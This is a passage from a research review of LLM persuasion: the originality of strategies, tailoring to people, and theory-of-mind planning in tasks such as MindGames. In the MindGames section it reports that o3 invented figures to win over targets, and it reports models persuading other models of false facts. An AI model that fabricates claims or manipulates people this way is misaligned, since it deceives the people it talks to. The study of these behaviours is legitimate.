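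Models may also be growing more alike. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, gave creative tasks to 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. When the models were asked for unusual uses for everyday objects, the average distance between different companies' models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On a broader set of users' requests, it fell only from 0.34 to just above 0.32. These results are preliminary. Patel and colleagues took one answer per model for each prompt, and some of the convergence could be in layout and style. *IDEAFix* (2026) reports that better prompts make single ideas more novel, but that the models' answers as a group stay within a shared range and lean strongly towards digital technology.

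None of this work shows that models are more repetitive than people on the same requests, because the comparison requires a pool of human answers. Such pools are becoming hard to collect. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot with online workers and dropped it because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

### Has anyone scored persuasion strategies this way?

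No published study appears to rate model-written persuasion strategies on both originality and feasibility, for either text or images. Studies of campaign and health-message ideas measure at most one of the two, or something close to it.

Advertising has received the most attention. *Creativity Benchmark* (2025), which compares marketing ideas, uses model judges to assess whether an idea is unique, unexpected and unforgettable. The judges are instructed not to reward safe or predictable work, but their instructions don't mention whether a client could afford the idea, so an unaffordable one could score well. *Galton's Law of Mediocrity* (2025) argues that models drift towards average advertising ideas, based on tests in which models condensed and rebuilt existing concepts.

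*Incorporating Different Verbal Cues to Improve Text-Based Computer-Delivered Health Messaging* (2024) describes a method that steers writers of health messages towards different themes. People found the resulting collections less repetitive, but this does not show whether any single message is new. A study of messages for smokers, which Noels and colleagues summarise, judged a model's texts by how closely they matched expert-written ones, so an original message would score lower.

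*CoSToM* (2026) comes closest to checking feasibility. Its scoring guide for persuasive dialogues marks down a reply that mentions resources absent from the situation, such as a free taxi for the father that nobody had arranged. But the same guide gives its top mark for strategy to established techniques such as the "foot in the door", which starts with a small request and follows it with a larger one. For images, raters in *PVP* (2025) judge a picture's effect, namely how willing a person with certain values would be to follow a message after seeing it.

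### Models that choose from known strategies

Researchers have done more work on whether models can pick a good strategy from a list. In *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025) had four models try to convince other models of false claims, for example that the writer Eugen Roth worked in Paris (he worked in Munich). An attempt counted as a success if the listening model then gave the false answer.

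When the instructions named no strategy, the persuaders relied on a few weak approaches. GPT-4o sorted the messages by strategy and put 71% of those from a small Llama model under "argument quality". Alibaba's Qwen and another small model, Falcon, used flattery most often. Yet when Ju and colleagues told the models to flatter, all four succeeded less often than with no instruction. Some other instructions helped. Llama's success rate rose from 29% to 42% when it was told to present the claim as scarce information, and Qwen's rose from 44% to 55% when it was told to simply repeat the claim.

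No strategy worked best for every model and subject. The facts covered four subjects, which were people, geography, culture and everyday life. GPT-4o was the only model for which the same strategy, easy and fluent wording, worked best in all four. Some of the other differences were very small. Falcon's two best strategies for everyday life, for example, differed by about one item out of 161. The evidence that the best strategy varies between models is much stronger than the evidence for any exact ranking within a subject.

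Ju and colleagues then trained the three smaller models on pairs of messages, one that had convinced the listener and one that had failed. The trained models used a somewhat wider mix of strategies, but this is weak evidence that they had learned to choose well. When no strategy was named, success rose by 1.3 percentage points for Llama and 1.6 for Falcon but fell by 3.6 for Qwen. Qwen also did worse with seven of the eleven named strategies.

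The experiment measures only success, and feasibility is hardly an issue because the model only has to write. In one message, GPT-4o posed as a scholar of European cultural history. A person using that strategy would need the credentials or have to lie about them.

*Persuading across Diverse Domains* (Jin, Ren and colleagues, 2024) presents PersuGPT, a model that chooses a strategy based on what the target seems to want. At each turn it summarises the target's intent, picks the next strategy and then writes a reply. If a neighbour asks whether a home alarm is expensive and complicated, PersuGPT classes the question as a sign of growing interest and replies by explaining how easy the alarm is to use. When GPT-4 followed the same steps, a model acting as judge chose PersuGPT's replies over GPT-4's 60.4% of the time. Human raters gave PersuGPT an average of 4.35 out of 5, compared with 4.17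 for GPT-4.

Reading intent seems to explain little of this lead. Adding that step to an otherwise similar trained model raised its win rate only from 46.7% to 47.8%, and the same step made ChatGPT worse. Most of the improvement came from further training, in which the program simulated how the conversation would continue after each of two possible replies and learned to favour the better reply.

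To train PersuGPT, Jin and colleagues had GPT-4 write 229,598 strategies for 13,000 everyday situations. About 97% of the strategies appear fewer than ten times, but this overstates their originality because many of the rare ones are familiar appeals with local detail. For example, "Highlight Python demand", for a conversation about learning to program, is the ordinary appeal to job prospects. The team also did not check whether the persuader could do what a strategy required. In the alarm example, the model promises to help set everything up, which it may not be able to do.

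*MA²P* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) starts from seven well-known principles of influence, including authority and social proof (evidence that other people are doing something). The system picks the principle with the most past successes in the same field, then adapts it to what the target seems to believe and want. With GPT-4o mini as the persuader, the success rate against a simulated target rose from 45% to 79%. Without the record of past successes it reached 66%, so experience with familiar principles accounted for 13 of the 34 percentage points gained.

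This method of choosing works against originality. The system counts successes and ignores failures, so a principle that worked in 60 of 100 attempts ranks above one that worked in 9 of 10. Each new success then makes the system more likely to choose the top-ranked principle again. Zhang and colleagues could rank principles by success rate and sometimes try a neglected one, though some of those attempts would fail.

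High success rates for these methods also depend on targets that are easy to persuade. In *A Thousand Faces* (2026), a method that plans its strategy succeeded in 89–100% of conversations on three older tests, including one based on the PersuGPT data. Against more demanding simulated targets, it succeeded in 37%, still more than the 20% the same model achieved without planning.

### Does a strategy need to be original?

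Persuasion resembles research in some relevant ways, which gives reason to expect similar results. People who read a plan can overlook the access or money it needs, and the part that impresses them may be the part nobody can carry out. Asking one model for hundreds of strategies will probably produce many repeats. However, no one has measured how much worse persuasion strategies do in practice than on paper.

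Unlike a research idea, a persuasion strategy doesn't have to be new. Repeating a known result earns a researcher little credit, but a father can be persuaded by an old argument. Research reviewers are experts in their subject, whereas outside raters judging a daughter's strategy for persuading her father would have to rely on her description of him. Strategies are also much faster to test, because a persuasive conversation takes minutes. A campaign can try several strategies on a few hundred people, while a research team would need months to test an idea.

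The best argument that originality is unnecessary is that plain information persuades people. In the project with 19 models, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the density of information explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all their conditions. A campaigner would probably recognise most of the models' facts and arguments, but they may be new to the person who hears them. Persuasion may depend on how a strategy compares with what that person has heard before, which none of the usual scores measure.

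On that view, originality matters most when the target already knows the usual argument and has rejected it. The father has heard for years that doctors catch things early, so another version of that argument is unlikely to persuade him. For the same reason, persuaders could have a problem if different models produce similar strategies. If every charity uses similar models, donors will keep seeing the same appeal, and it may become less effective.

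The experiments on information can't settle this, because they varied how much the model said without controlling how much of it was new to the listener. In a direct test, researchers would ask people beforehand which claims they already knew, then give everyone the same number of claims and vary how many were new to them.

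## Fit to the person and the situation

Contextual fit is how well a strategy suits a particular target, relationship and situation, including whether the argument is new to the listener. For example, presenting a check-up as a way to keep driving suits a father who is proud of his driving, but works badly if he already suspects that his eyesight is failing, because he could then lose his licence as a result of the check-up. The strategy is equally original and feasible in both cases.

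Tailoring means changing a message or strategy according to what the persuader knows about the target. The result can still fit the target badly. A model that knows only the father's age and politics may write a letter based on a stereotype of a 62-year-old man, and a letter written for a general reader may suit him better.

### Picking, writing and adjusting

Researchers use "personalisation" for at least three practices. One is choosing a message for a group, such as when a clinic sends older patients a letter about staying mobile and younger ones a letter about sport. Another is writing for an individual from a profile, such as a list of the father's age, job and opinions. The third is adjusting the message during a conversation. If the father mentions that he can no longer read road signs, a model can drop the driving argument even if it knew nothing about him beforehand.

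Choosing from existing messages to suit each person is much older than language models, and it lets the persuader test every message before sending it. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) used real Facebook advertisements from British politics. A language model scored how much each would appeal to people who are open to new experiences. In samples of 440 and 804 people, participants found an advertisement more persuasive when its score was close to their own openness. When a model writes a new message for each person, the persuader can't test it in advance and has to rely on the model's prediction of what such a person wants to hear.

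### How the comparison changes the result

Suppose a clinic writes message A for patients who live alone and message B for patients with families, and the two groups are the same size. The table shows how many points each message moves each group towards having a check-up.

| What the clinic sends | Patients living alone | Patients with families | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to everyone | 8 | 4 | 6 |
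| B to everyone | 5 | 6 | 5.5 |
| Each group its own message | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Each group the other's message | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |

Tailoring gains 2.5 points over deliberate mismatching but only 1 point over sending everyone message A. The larger figure interests psychologists because it shows that the match between message and reader matters. A clinic deciding whether to collect data on its patients needs the smaller figure, since it would never send people the wrong message on purpose.

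Tailoring can beat mismatching and still do worse than sending everyone the same message. If message B moved patients with families by only 3 points, tailoring would average 5.5, which is a point better than mismatching but half a point worse than sending A to everyone. Tailoring beats the best single message only when different groups have different best messages and the persuader can match each group to its best message.

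In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4 write political messages of about 200 words for 8,587 Americans. For some readers, the model used between one and nine true facts about them, such as their age, religion and party. For others, it used false facts or none. Accurately tailored messages moved opinion by 4.8 points relative to people who read nothing, falsely tailored messages by 3.1 and untailored messages by 6.2. The differences between accurate tailoring and the other two conditions could be due to chance, but false tailoring was clearly less persuasive than none.

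On two of the four issues, accurate tailoring did significantly worse than the generic message. For sanctions against China, the effect fell from 11.9 points to 7.3, and for support for NATO, from 8.4 to 5.6. Each additional fact given to the model added about 0.1 points to the effect, which was indistinguishable from zero.

Imitating the reader's party gave similar results. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, told GPT-4 to adopt the language and beliefs of Democrats or Republicans without naming the party. Their 4,955 American participants read messages for or against three disputed positions. Overall, messages in the style of the reader's own party were not significantly more persuasive than messages in the style of the other party. Exceptions included a 4.3-point advantage for messages claiming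 that American elections are rigged and a 3.7-point advantage for messages against vaccine mandates. Messages in the reader's party style showed signs of an advantage over messages with no party style only on rigged elections, and that 2.6-point difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

### Where tailoring has worked

The most favourable evidence for matching messages to people comes mainly from comparisons with mismatched messages. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) ran seven experiments with 1,788 participants for *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*. In the first, GPT-3 wrote one iPhone advertisement for someone "extraverted and enthusiastic" and another for someone "reserved and quiet", and participants said which they found more effective. The more extraverted they were, the more they favoured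 the extravert's version. Across the seven experiments, 30 of 33 tests showed effects in the expected direction, and 20 were statistically significant. As Matz and colleagues acknowledge, most of these tests can't separate the benefit of a matched message from the harm of a mismatched one.

The last experiment by Matz and colleagues did include generic advertisements. Earlier surveys had measured the personalities of its 297 participants, and ChatGPT wrote advertisements tailored to each person's most pronounced trait. People who first saw a tailored advertisement for a weekend in Rome were willing to pay $117 more for the trip than those who first saw a generic one. For a pair of Nike sneakers the difference was $5, which could be due to chance. The generic advertisements came from a one-line request, and the researchers did not try to find the best of several. In the published examples,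 the tailored Rome advertisements are also longer than the generic one, so some of the gain may come from extra detail.

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, a newer trial with real donations, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) asked people to divide a 10-cent bonus between themselves and six cancer charities after reading a short social media post for each. GPT-4.5 and human writers wrote generic posts and posts tailored to 24 groups defined by age, gender, politics and religiosity. In the first experiment, with 658 people, tailored posts raised no more than generic ones, but posts written for the opposite kind of person did worse. For instance, an older, religious, right-leaning man might see a post written for a young, secular, left-leaning woman.

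In the second experiment, with 642 people, each tailored post received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for a generic post and 11.0% for a mismatched one. The gain over generic posts was only about a quarter of a cent per post, and it's unclear whether the model's tailoring contributed to it. Caffier and colleagues reused GPT-4.5's posts from the first experiment, and readers rated its generic and tailored posts equally persuasive. The human posts were new, and this time the writers tailored posts to people like themselves. The experiment was too imprecise to show whether tailoring helped the human posts and the model's posts by different amounts.

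### Personal data in conversations

The best-known figure on tailoring comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), and it is easy to misread. In the experiment, 900 Americans each debated an assigned side of a question, such as whether students should wear school uniforms, for about ten minutes against another participant or GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the person they were debating: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

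When GPT-4 had the personal data, the odds that a participant would end up agreeing more with the opponent were 81.2% higher than with a human who had no data. This means that when one of the two persuaders did better, it was GPT-4 about 64% of the time, not that 81% more people changed their minds. The 81.2% combines the effect of using a model with the effect of giving it data. GPT-4 without the data had odds 21.9% higher than the human's, a difference that could be due to chance. Dividing 1.812 by 1.219 gives about 1.49, so the data raised GPT-4's odds by roughly 49%.

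The original article called this last difference statistically significant because of a calculation error. According to the *Author Correction* that Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues published in September 2026, the plausible range runs from a 2.9% decrease to a 127.6% increase. The result suggests that tailoring helps but doesn't establish it. A month later, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) still cited 81.2% as the gain over a persuader without personal data, and described a consensus that personalisation is decisive. Every persuasive text in that paper's experiment was tailored, so its results can't test the claim.

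The project with 19 models gives a much more precise estimate. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of using personal data. They added the participant's initial rating and reasons to the model's instructions, trained models on conversations labelled with this kind of information and nine other facts about the participant, and gave all of this information to the reward model that chose between draft replies. Together these methods added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, with a plausible range of 0.22 to 0.64. No single method added more than 1 point.

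Fit may still matter in a conversation despite this small figure, because the models without personal data could also read what participants wrote and adjust to it. The experiment measured only what a profile adds to that. If the father explains in his second message why he distrusts doctors, a profile containing the same information would add little. A test of adjustment itself would compare a model that responds to the target's objections with one that delivers the same amount of information regardless of what the target says. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, compared tailored messages and interactive ones with a generic message on controversial American issues, and found that neither was clearly more persuasive than the generic message.

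### Why the results differ

The choice of comparison explains much of the disagreement. Matched messages often beat mismatched ones, but they beat generic messages less often and usually by little. Differences in what researchers measured explain some of the rest. In one of Matz and colleagues' experiments, participants saw only one version of each message. They rated the matched versions as more effective but were not willing to pay significantly more. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes similar gaps in conversations about charity, where changing a model's emotional language affected trust and empathy but did not consistently change donations.

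The quality of the personal data is more disputed. In a letter, Jacob Teeny and Sandra Matz objected that Hackenburg and Margetts had used simple demographic facts instead of psychological traits, and that GPT-4 had barely tailored its messages. In their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts accepted that the tailoring was slight, but pointed out that party, age and race strongly shape political views, and that campaigns can obtain these facts but rarely know anyone's personality. The 19-model project weakens the objection further, because its models received each person's own reasons for their opinion and still became only slightly more persuasive.

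A model can also misuse accurate data. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that GPT-4 may reduce a varied group to its most typical member and write stereotyped text. In the party experiment, readers correctly identified which party the model was imitating only 46% of the time. When Matz and colleagues gave ChatGPT a whole personality profile, it wrote one sentence for each trait, so they went back to using a single trait. These models all date from 2023 or earlier, and newer ones may combine such details better.

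The medium matters because, in a short message, a sentence that appeals to the reader's identity takes the place of one that could have stated a fact. This makes the message less persuasive if persuasion comes mostly from facts. Hackenburg and Margetts also told GPT-4 to hide the tailoring, which ruled out one way tailoring might work. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) notes that openly signalling that a message is for the reader can raise attention.

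Some topics offer more good arguments to choose from than others. An advertisement for a weekend in Rome can focus on ruins, restaurants or nightclubs without weakening its case, but the strongest argument for sanctions against China may be the same for nearly everyone. Hackenburg and Margetts describe earlier work by Ben Tappin and colleagues in which messages targeted by demographic and political traits were more persuasive than untargeted ones on only some issues.

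### Ψ-Bench: a test of fit with simulated people

Experiments on people show whether tailoring makes persuasion more effective on average, but not whether a given model can work out what suits a stranger. *Ψ-Bench* (Han, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests this ability automatically, using 500 debates from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, 90 requests for psychological help and 100 everyday requests, such as asking for a lift to the airport.

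The researchers first give each simulated target a persona. For a debate, they take statistics about the person who wrote the original post, including which topics the person reads about and how long and confident their sentences are. DeepSeek-v3.2 turns these into a profile with an occupation, hobbies, personality, political views and manner of speaking. If the statistics don't settle a detail, the researchers instruct the model to choose one plausible answer and state it as certain. For the other two tasks, they adapt profiles from an existing collection and add a line that makes the target stubborn, because models simulating people are too easily persuaded.

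DeepSeek-v3.2 also plays the target. It opens the conversation, and the persuader has three rounds to change the target's mind without seeing its profile. The target replies in character and never rates its own opinion. Another copy of DeepSeek-v3.2 then reads the conversation and scores three things out of 9: the quality of the conversation, how well the persuader adapted to the target, and how far the target's opinion seems to have moved. The table shows the last of these scores for five of the ten models tested.

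| Persuader | Debates | Psychological help | Everyday requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 6.12 | 5.37 | 5.88 | 5.79 |
| Qwen3-80B | 4.20 | 6.10 | 5.85 | 5.38 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 5.71 | 6.04 | 3.92 | 5.22 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.89 | 5.77 | 3.66 | 5.11 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.51 | 4.53 | 4.12 | 4.05 |

Most models wrote well, scoring above 7 for quality, but did not persuade much. One persuader sensibly recommended journaling and relaxation exercises, but these were a poor fit for a target whose profile described someone who wants quick results. No model was best at everything. GPT-5.1 led in debates but was below average at psychological help, while the reverse was true of Qwen3-80B.

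When Han and colleagues showed the persuaders the target's true profile and told them to plan around it, their scores for adapting rose by 41% and their scores for moving the target by 18%. In the 19-model project, personal data increased the effect on real people by only about 5%. The measures differ, but there is also good reason to expect a larger gain in the simulation, because a simulated target is made from its profile. A persuader who has read that profile knows almost everything there is to know about the target, far more than six facts can tell it about a real person.

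Part of the gain may also come from the planning. Han and colleagues gave two persuaders the profile of a very different person and report that this had little effect on average. But the wrong profile lowered Qwen3-8B's score on everyday requests from 4.12 to 3.02, and raised DeepSeek-v3.2's score in debates from 4.81 to 5.17, about a third of the gain from the true profile. Thinking about any particular reader may sometimes help a model argue more concretely.

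The simulated targets resemble real people only moderately. On real forum debates, the judge ranked a successful exchange above a failed one 96% of the time. When the researchers replaced the forum user's last reply with one written by the simulated target, the judge's scores matched the real outcome only 67% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Without a persona the figure was 61%, so the persona made the target somewhat more realistic. In a small check, five people each debated a persuader, and so did simulated targets built from their self-descriptions. Across 50 conversations, the persuasion scores of the people and their simulated counterparts had a correlation of 0.45.

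### What a profile leaves out

A profile describes the target but not the target's relationship with the persuader. "Do it for me" may work from the target's daughter but would be absurd from a clinic's chatbot. Whether someone agrees to give a lift to the airport depends on who is asking and what the two have done for each other. The profiles in Ψ-Bench have fields for age, religion and family status but none for this history, so any clue to it has to come from the request itself.

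Relationships also develop through repeated contact. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a model every day for five days. One version of the model had their answers to a long survey, another had the earlier conversations, and a third had no information about them. The repeated conversations affected how close people felt to the model, and how competent and useful they found it, more than personalisation did. The model gave advice rather than arguing for a position, but the result suggests that a persuader who returns every day could gain a standing with people that it would not get from a profile of them.

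Matching a message to someone's personality also leaves out timing. When Matz and colleagues retested people's personalities after six to nine months, the results correlated at 0.88 with the earlier ones. Such a stable trait can't help the daughter decide whether to raise the check-up today or next month. A letter from the licensing office or a friend's illness could make the same sentence welcome or unbearable.

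Culture is harder to put into a profile than age or occupation. A daughter who openly worries about her father's health may be showing affection in one family but embarrassing him in another, and a profile that gives only his nationality wouldn't show which is the case. Most Ψ-Bench profiles outside the debates have a field for cultural identity, but Han and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated targets can't represent the full range of cultural norms. Nearly all the human experiments described here recruited Americans or Britons.

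## Planning around what a target knows and wants

A persuader without a profile has to learn about the target during the conversation. For example, a daughter who wants her father to have a check-up might ask him what he thinks check-ups are for and what he would most hate to give up. If he says that they are for people who feel ill and that he would hate to stop driving, she can predict that learning that high blood pressure usually has no symptoms will affect him more than another talk about early diagnosis, so she tells him only that.

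Tailoring persuasion to a target requires theory of mind, the capacity to understand others' behaviour through what they know, believe and want. Psychologists often test it with stories. In one, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, someone moves it to a box, and a child has to say where Sally will look for it. Language models have answered many such questions correctly, but a simple rule, that people look for things where they last saw them, also gives the right answer. The child also only has to watch. Planning with theory of mind is harder because the persuader has to find out what the target knows and wants, predict how a piece of information would change the target's choice, and act on that prediction.

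### The MindGames task

Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, introduced MindGames, a chat game that tests whether a persuader can plan around what a target knows and wants. The two discuss three proposals, for example three policies on language models. Each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't change each of three attributes, such as the models' safety, the speed of development and public trust, so there are nine facts about the proposals' effects. The persuader knows all nine and wants the target to choose a particular proposal, but the target knows only five. The target likes, dislikes or doesn't care about each attribute. A proposal gains a point for each liked attribute it raises and each disliked attribute it lowers, and loses a point for each change in the opposite direction.

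The researchers selected games in which the target initially favours one of two rival proposals and would switch to the other if it learned all the facts. It chooses the persuader's proposal only if it learns two particular facts and not the rest.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the persuader wants proposal A and the target, who likes safety, speed and trust, favours C. The starting scores below are an illustration that fits this example.

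| What the target learns, in order | A | B | C | Its choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 0 | 0 | 1 | C |
| A speeds up development | 1 | 0 | 1 | C |
| C makes the models less safe | 1 | 0 | 0 | A |
| B speeds up development and raises trust | 1 | 2 | 0 | B |

After the first disclosure, A and C are tied, and the target keeps its earlier choice. The persuader wins with the second disclosure but loses if it goes on to describe B's advantages.

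In the revealed condition, the persuader can see what the target knows and values, and could win with a single message. In the hidden condition, it has to ask. A persuader who blurts out facts at random rarely wins, even though there are only three proposals. Of the nine facts, two are necessary, two are fatal and five make no difference. If the persuader makes *n* random disclosures, possibly repeating itself, its chance of revealing both necessary facts and neither fatal one is

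(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first factor is the chance of never disclosing a fatal fact. The bracket is the chance that both necessary facts come up when every disclosure is drawn from the other seven facts. The product peaks at 7.5%, with six disclosures.

### A target that only the right facts can move

In their first experiment, Moore and colleagues used a program as the target, a rational bot that always chose the proposal with the highest score. It answered questions truthfully but never volunteered information, and eloquence and emotional appeals had no effect on it. OpenAI's reasoning model o3, from April 2025, played about 200 games in each condition. They compared o3 with 124 people who had played about as many games for the 2025 study.

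In the hidden condition, o3 won 6% of its games, no better than chance, while people won 29%. In the revealed condition, o3 won 65% and people won 22%.

In hidden games, people asked an average of 6.1 questions about what the bot knew or wanted and disclosed 2.5 facts, close to the two they needed. The model asked 4.7 questions and disclosed 5.3 facts. In one published game, o3 sent three messages praising a proposal because it would speed up AI development and raise public trust, before it asked about the bot's values and learned that the bot disliked both effects. It then made up figures for the size of each effect, and the bot ignored them.

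People's 29% success rate is well above chance but doesn't show that everyone can plan this way. Some won every game they played and others won none. People also did no better when they could see the bot's values, although that should have made the game much easier. In the 2025 study, Moore and colleagues suspected that many participants struggled to read and understand the instructions. A persuader has to keep track of up to seventeen pieces of information.

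A persuader can also win without predicting the target's values. In the example above, it could ask which proposal the target favours, reveal everything about that proposal and the one it is arguing for, and never mention the third. It would win without asking about safety, speed or trust. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that beating the chance rate does not rule out simple rules like this.

### People as targets

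People then replaced the bot as targets. In the role-play experiment, targets received a set of values to act on and earned a bonus for choosing the proposal that best fit those values. In the final experiment, targets kept their own values, which the researchers had estimated with a survey. In that experiment's revealed condition, persuaders saw some of the target's survey answers.

The table shows how often each persuader won. The last two columns give the average number of questions and disclosures per game in the hidden condition.

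| Target | Persuader | Hidden | Revealed | Questions | Disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational bot | o3 | 6% | 65% | 4.7 | 5.3 |
| Rational bot | People | 29% | 22% | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| Role-players | o3 | 51% | 66% | 0.4 | 4.4 |
| Role-players | People | 34% | 35% | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| People with their own values | o3 | 43% | 94% | 0.6 | 5.1 |
| People with their own values | People | 37% | 54% | 1.3 | 2.6 |

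The model that did no better than chance against the bot persuaded about half of the role-players while asking them almost no questions. It asked role-players more questions when it could already see the answers (2.2 per game) than in the hidden condition (0.4 per game).

The percentages for human targets come from few games. The researchers dropped every game in which the target's first choice did not match the values the target was supposed to have. This removed 182 of the 366 completed games with role-players and 224 of the 370 with people's own values. The largest share was removed for o3 in the revealed condition of the final experiment, where 65 of 83 games were dropped, so the 94% is 17 wins out of 18. The 43% for o3 with hidden values is 10 wins out of 23. The same rule removed only about half of the human persuaders' games in that experiment, so the remaining targets may differ between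 the two groups.

When the researchers included the dropped games, o3 no longer did significantly better with revealed values than with hidden ones in the final experiment. It still outperformed human persuaders in the revealed condition in both experiments, and in the final experiment the larger sample also gave it a significant lead in the hidden condition. The evidence that o3 persuades people better than humans do is therefore fairly good, but the jump from 43% to 94% is not reliable.

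### Why people were easier to persuade than the bot

Moore and colleagues worked out what the bot would have chosen after hearing the facts raised in each conversation. In the hidden role-play games, it would have chosen the persuader's proposal 2% of the time, whether the persuader was o3 or a person. The role-players chose it 51% of the time when the persuader was o3 and 34% when it was a person, so something other than well-chosen facts must have persuaded them.

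Ties account for part of the gap. When two proposals were equally good for the bot, it stuck with its earlier choice, whereas a person could switch without losing anything. In 20% of the role-play games, the target chose differently from the bot, but the choice was equally good by the assigned values. In another 19%, the target's choice was better than the bot's, and it was never worse. So the role-players weren't giving in to bad arguments that the bot would have resisted, at least when judged by the assigned values.

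People also volunteer information. A role-player might ask which option does most for the environment, revealing a value that the bot would not have volunteered. This explains how a persuader could manage with few questions, but not why it succeeded. If o3 had used these hints to pick the right facts, the same facts would have convinced the bot.

Persuaders could also make claims beyond the nine facts. In a game about school lunches, o3 told a role-player that a wider menu would raise food waste by 15–20%. In one about ocean energy, it said reefs around the turbines would raise local biodiversity by over 20% and towns would receive 2% of the revenue from power sales. The game specifies only whether each proposal raises, lowers or doesn't affect an attribute, so o3 made these details up. The targets had no way to check them, and both chose o3's proposal, so some of its success was not rational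 persuasion.

The researchers suspect that o3 won by flooding people with information, which would fit the evidence from political conversations. Their figures give this little support. Among role-players, o3 stayed ahead after the researchers adjusted for the number of facts disclosed and the length of the messages, and neither more facts nor longer messages were associated with more success. But this is a poor test of the explanation. The game contains only nine facts, the count leaves out invented details, and o3's messages were about three times as long as people's, which makes it hard to separate the effect of length from the effect of the persuader being o3.

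### What o3's failure against the bot means

Moore and colleagues conclude that people and o3 have different styles of theory of mind. They argue that people can treat beliefs and desires as causes of behaviour and work out how to change them, while o3 relies on associations, such as the link between a known preference and an argument that appeals to it. Associations are enough when the model is shown the target's values, but they don't lead it to find out values it hasn't been shown.

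A narrower explanation is that o3 can predict how a fact will change a choice but fails to collect the information it needs. Its 65% in the revealed condition supports this, because there it had to make the prediction but didn't have to ask. The 2025 study also supports it. With hidden values, an earlier OpenAI model, o1-preview, won about 20% of its games, and a hint that it might want to ask about the target's preferences did not help. It won 60% after seeing one example of a successful game, and 80% when the researchers required it to choose at each turn between asking and disclosing, about as often as with revealed values. These figures come from only 20 games per variant.

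A model that wins 80% of games when the format includes a reminder to ask questions can evidently use the answers. Its failure to ask unprompted might be a habit from training more than a gap in understanding. Developers train models largely on conversations with cooperative people, who usually share information readily.

The researchers list other possible causes, including weak planning over several steps and mistakes by GPT-4o, which sorted the persuaders' messages for the bot. A person checked 74 messages and found that GPT-4o had missed 8 of the 34 that disclosed something. A persuader could have revealed a necessary fact and received no credit for it, though this would have hurt human players as well.

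### Later models and richer data

The result for o3 may not hold for the models of late 2026. Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) tested models somewhat newer than o3 on a related skill, producing beliefs through actions instead of talk, in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*. The model receives a goal, such as making a character named Olivia believe that a clock is in the cupboard when it isn't. It could put the clock in the cupboard while Olivia watches, send her out of the room, and then take the clock out again. Harder goals concern what one character believes about another's beliefs, or combine up to three beliefs.

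GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of the 600 tasks and was the only one of six models to beat the human participants. On the tasks that involved a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in 48% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 34%. The researchers also turned each task into questions about a finished story. Sonnet answered everything correctly for 81% of the false-belief tasks, far more than the 48% it could carry out. Other models also showed a clear gap between understanding a story about beliefs and bringing those beliefs about, but GPT-5's two figures were nearly equal, at 77% for answering and 80% for acting.

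This doesn't show that GPT-5 would win MindGames with hidden values, because the characters in this task have no wishes and go wherever the model sends them, and the model can see everything that happens. The task resembles the revealed condition of MindGames, where o3 already did well.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Should Be Double-Blind*, object to the common practice of having one model write both sides of a dialogue, because the imaginary target then tends to know the persuader's plan. For example, a traveller who likes famous sights may complain about crowds just before the persuader recommends somewhere quiet. The conversations in their dataset, CToMPersu, are built around what the target believes and wants, but separate models play the two roles and the persuader can't see this information.

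The dataset is designed around the rule that a persuader needs both a belief and a desire to be in place to get someone to act, but can stop them by removing either one. For example, a person goes to the post office only if they think it is open and have a letter to send. By the same rule, the father will book a check-up only if he thinks it can find something useful and he cares about what it finds. But he will drop his objection if he stops believing that doctors invent problems, or if he no longer minds if they do.

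Zhang and colleagues' method of hiding the truth about the target from the persuader has a weakness. A third model, the observer, compares the persuader's guesses about the target with the truth. When a guess is wrong, the observer sends a correction and the persuader writes a new dialogue. In one case the persuader kept talking about a holiday budget that was already settled, and the observer steered it towards the target's wish to relax. The 6,275 finished dialogues are useful as examples to learn from, but they can't show how well a model reads people unaided, because the persuader had help.

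In *Think Thrice Before You Speak*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) labelled each turn of 504 persuasive dialogues with the target's attitude (against, hesitant or in favour), the beliefs behind it and the persuader's strategy. Qwen3-8B, a small model that could draw on stored experience from similar cases, was 1.2% better than GPT-5 at predicting attitudes and 22.8% better at predicting beliefs. Telling whether someone is reluctant seems to be much easier than telling why. However, some of the small model's lead may come from learning how the annotators phrased things, and neither model had to act on its predictions.

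### Bayesian persuasion

The MindGames bot accepts every fact it is given and doesn't account for what the persuader has left out. Most people would be more suspicious of someone who wants something from them. In 2011 the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow analysed how much a persuader can influence a target who is fully rational and knows that the information is selective. In their theory, Bayesian persuasion, the persuader commits in advance to a rule for revealing information, and the target knows the rule.

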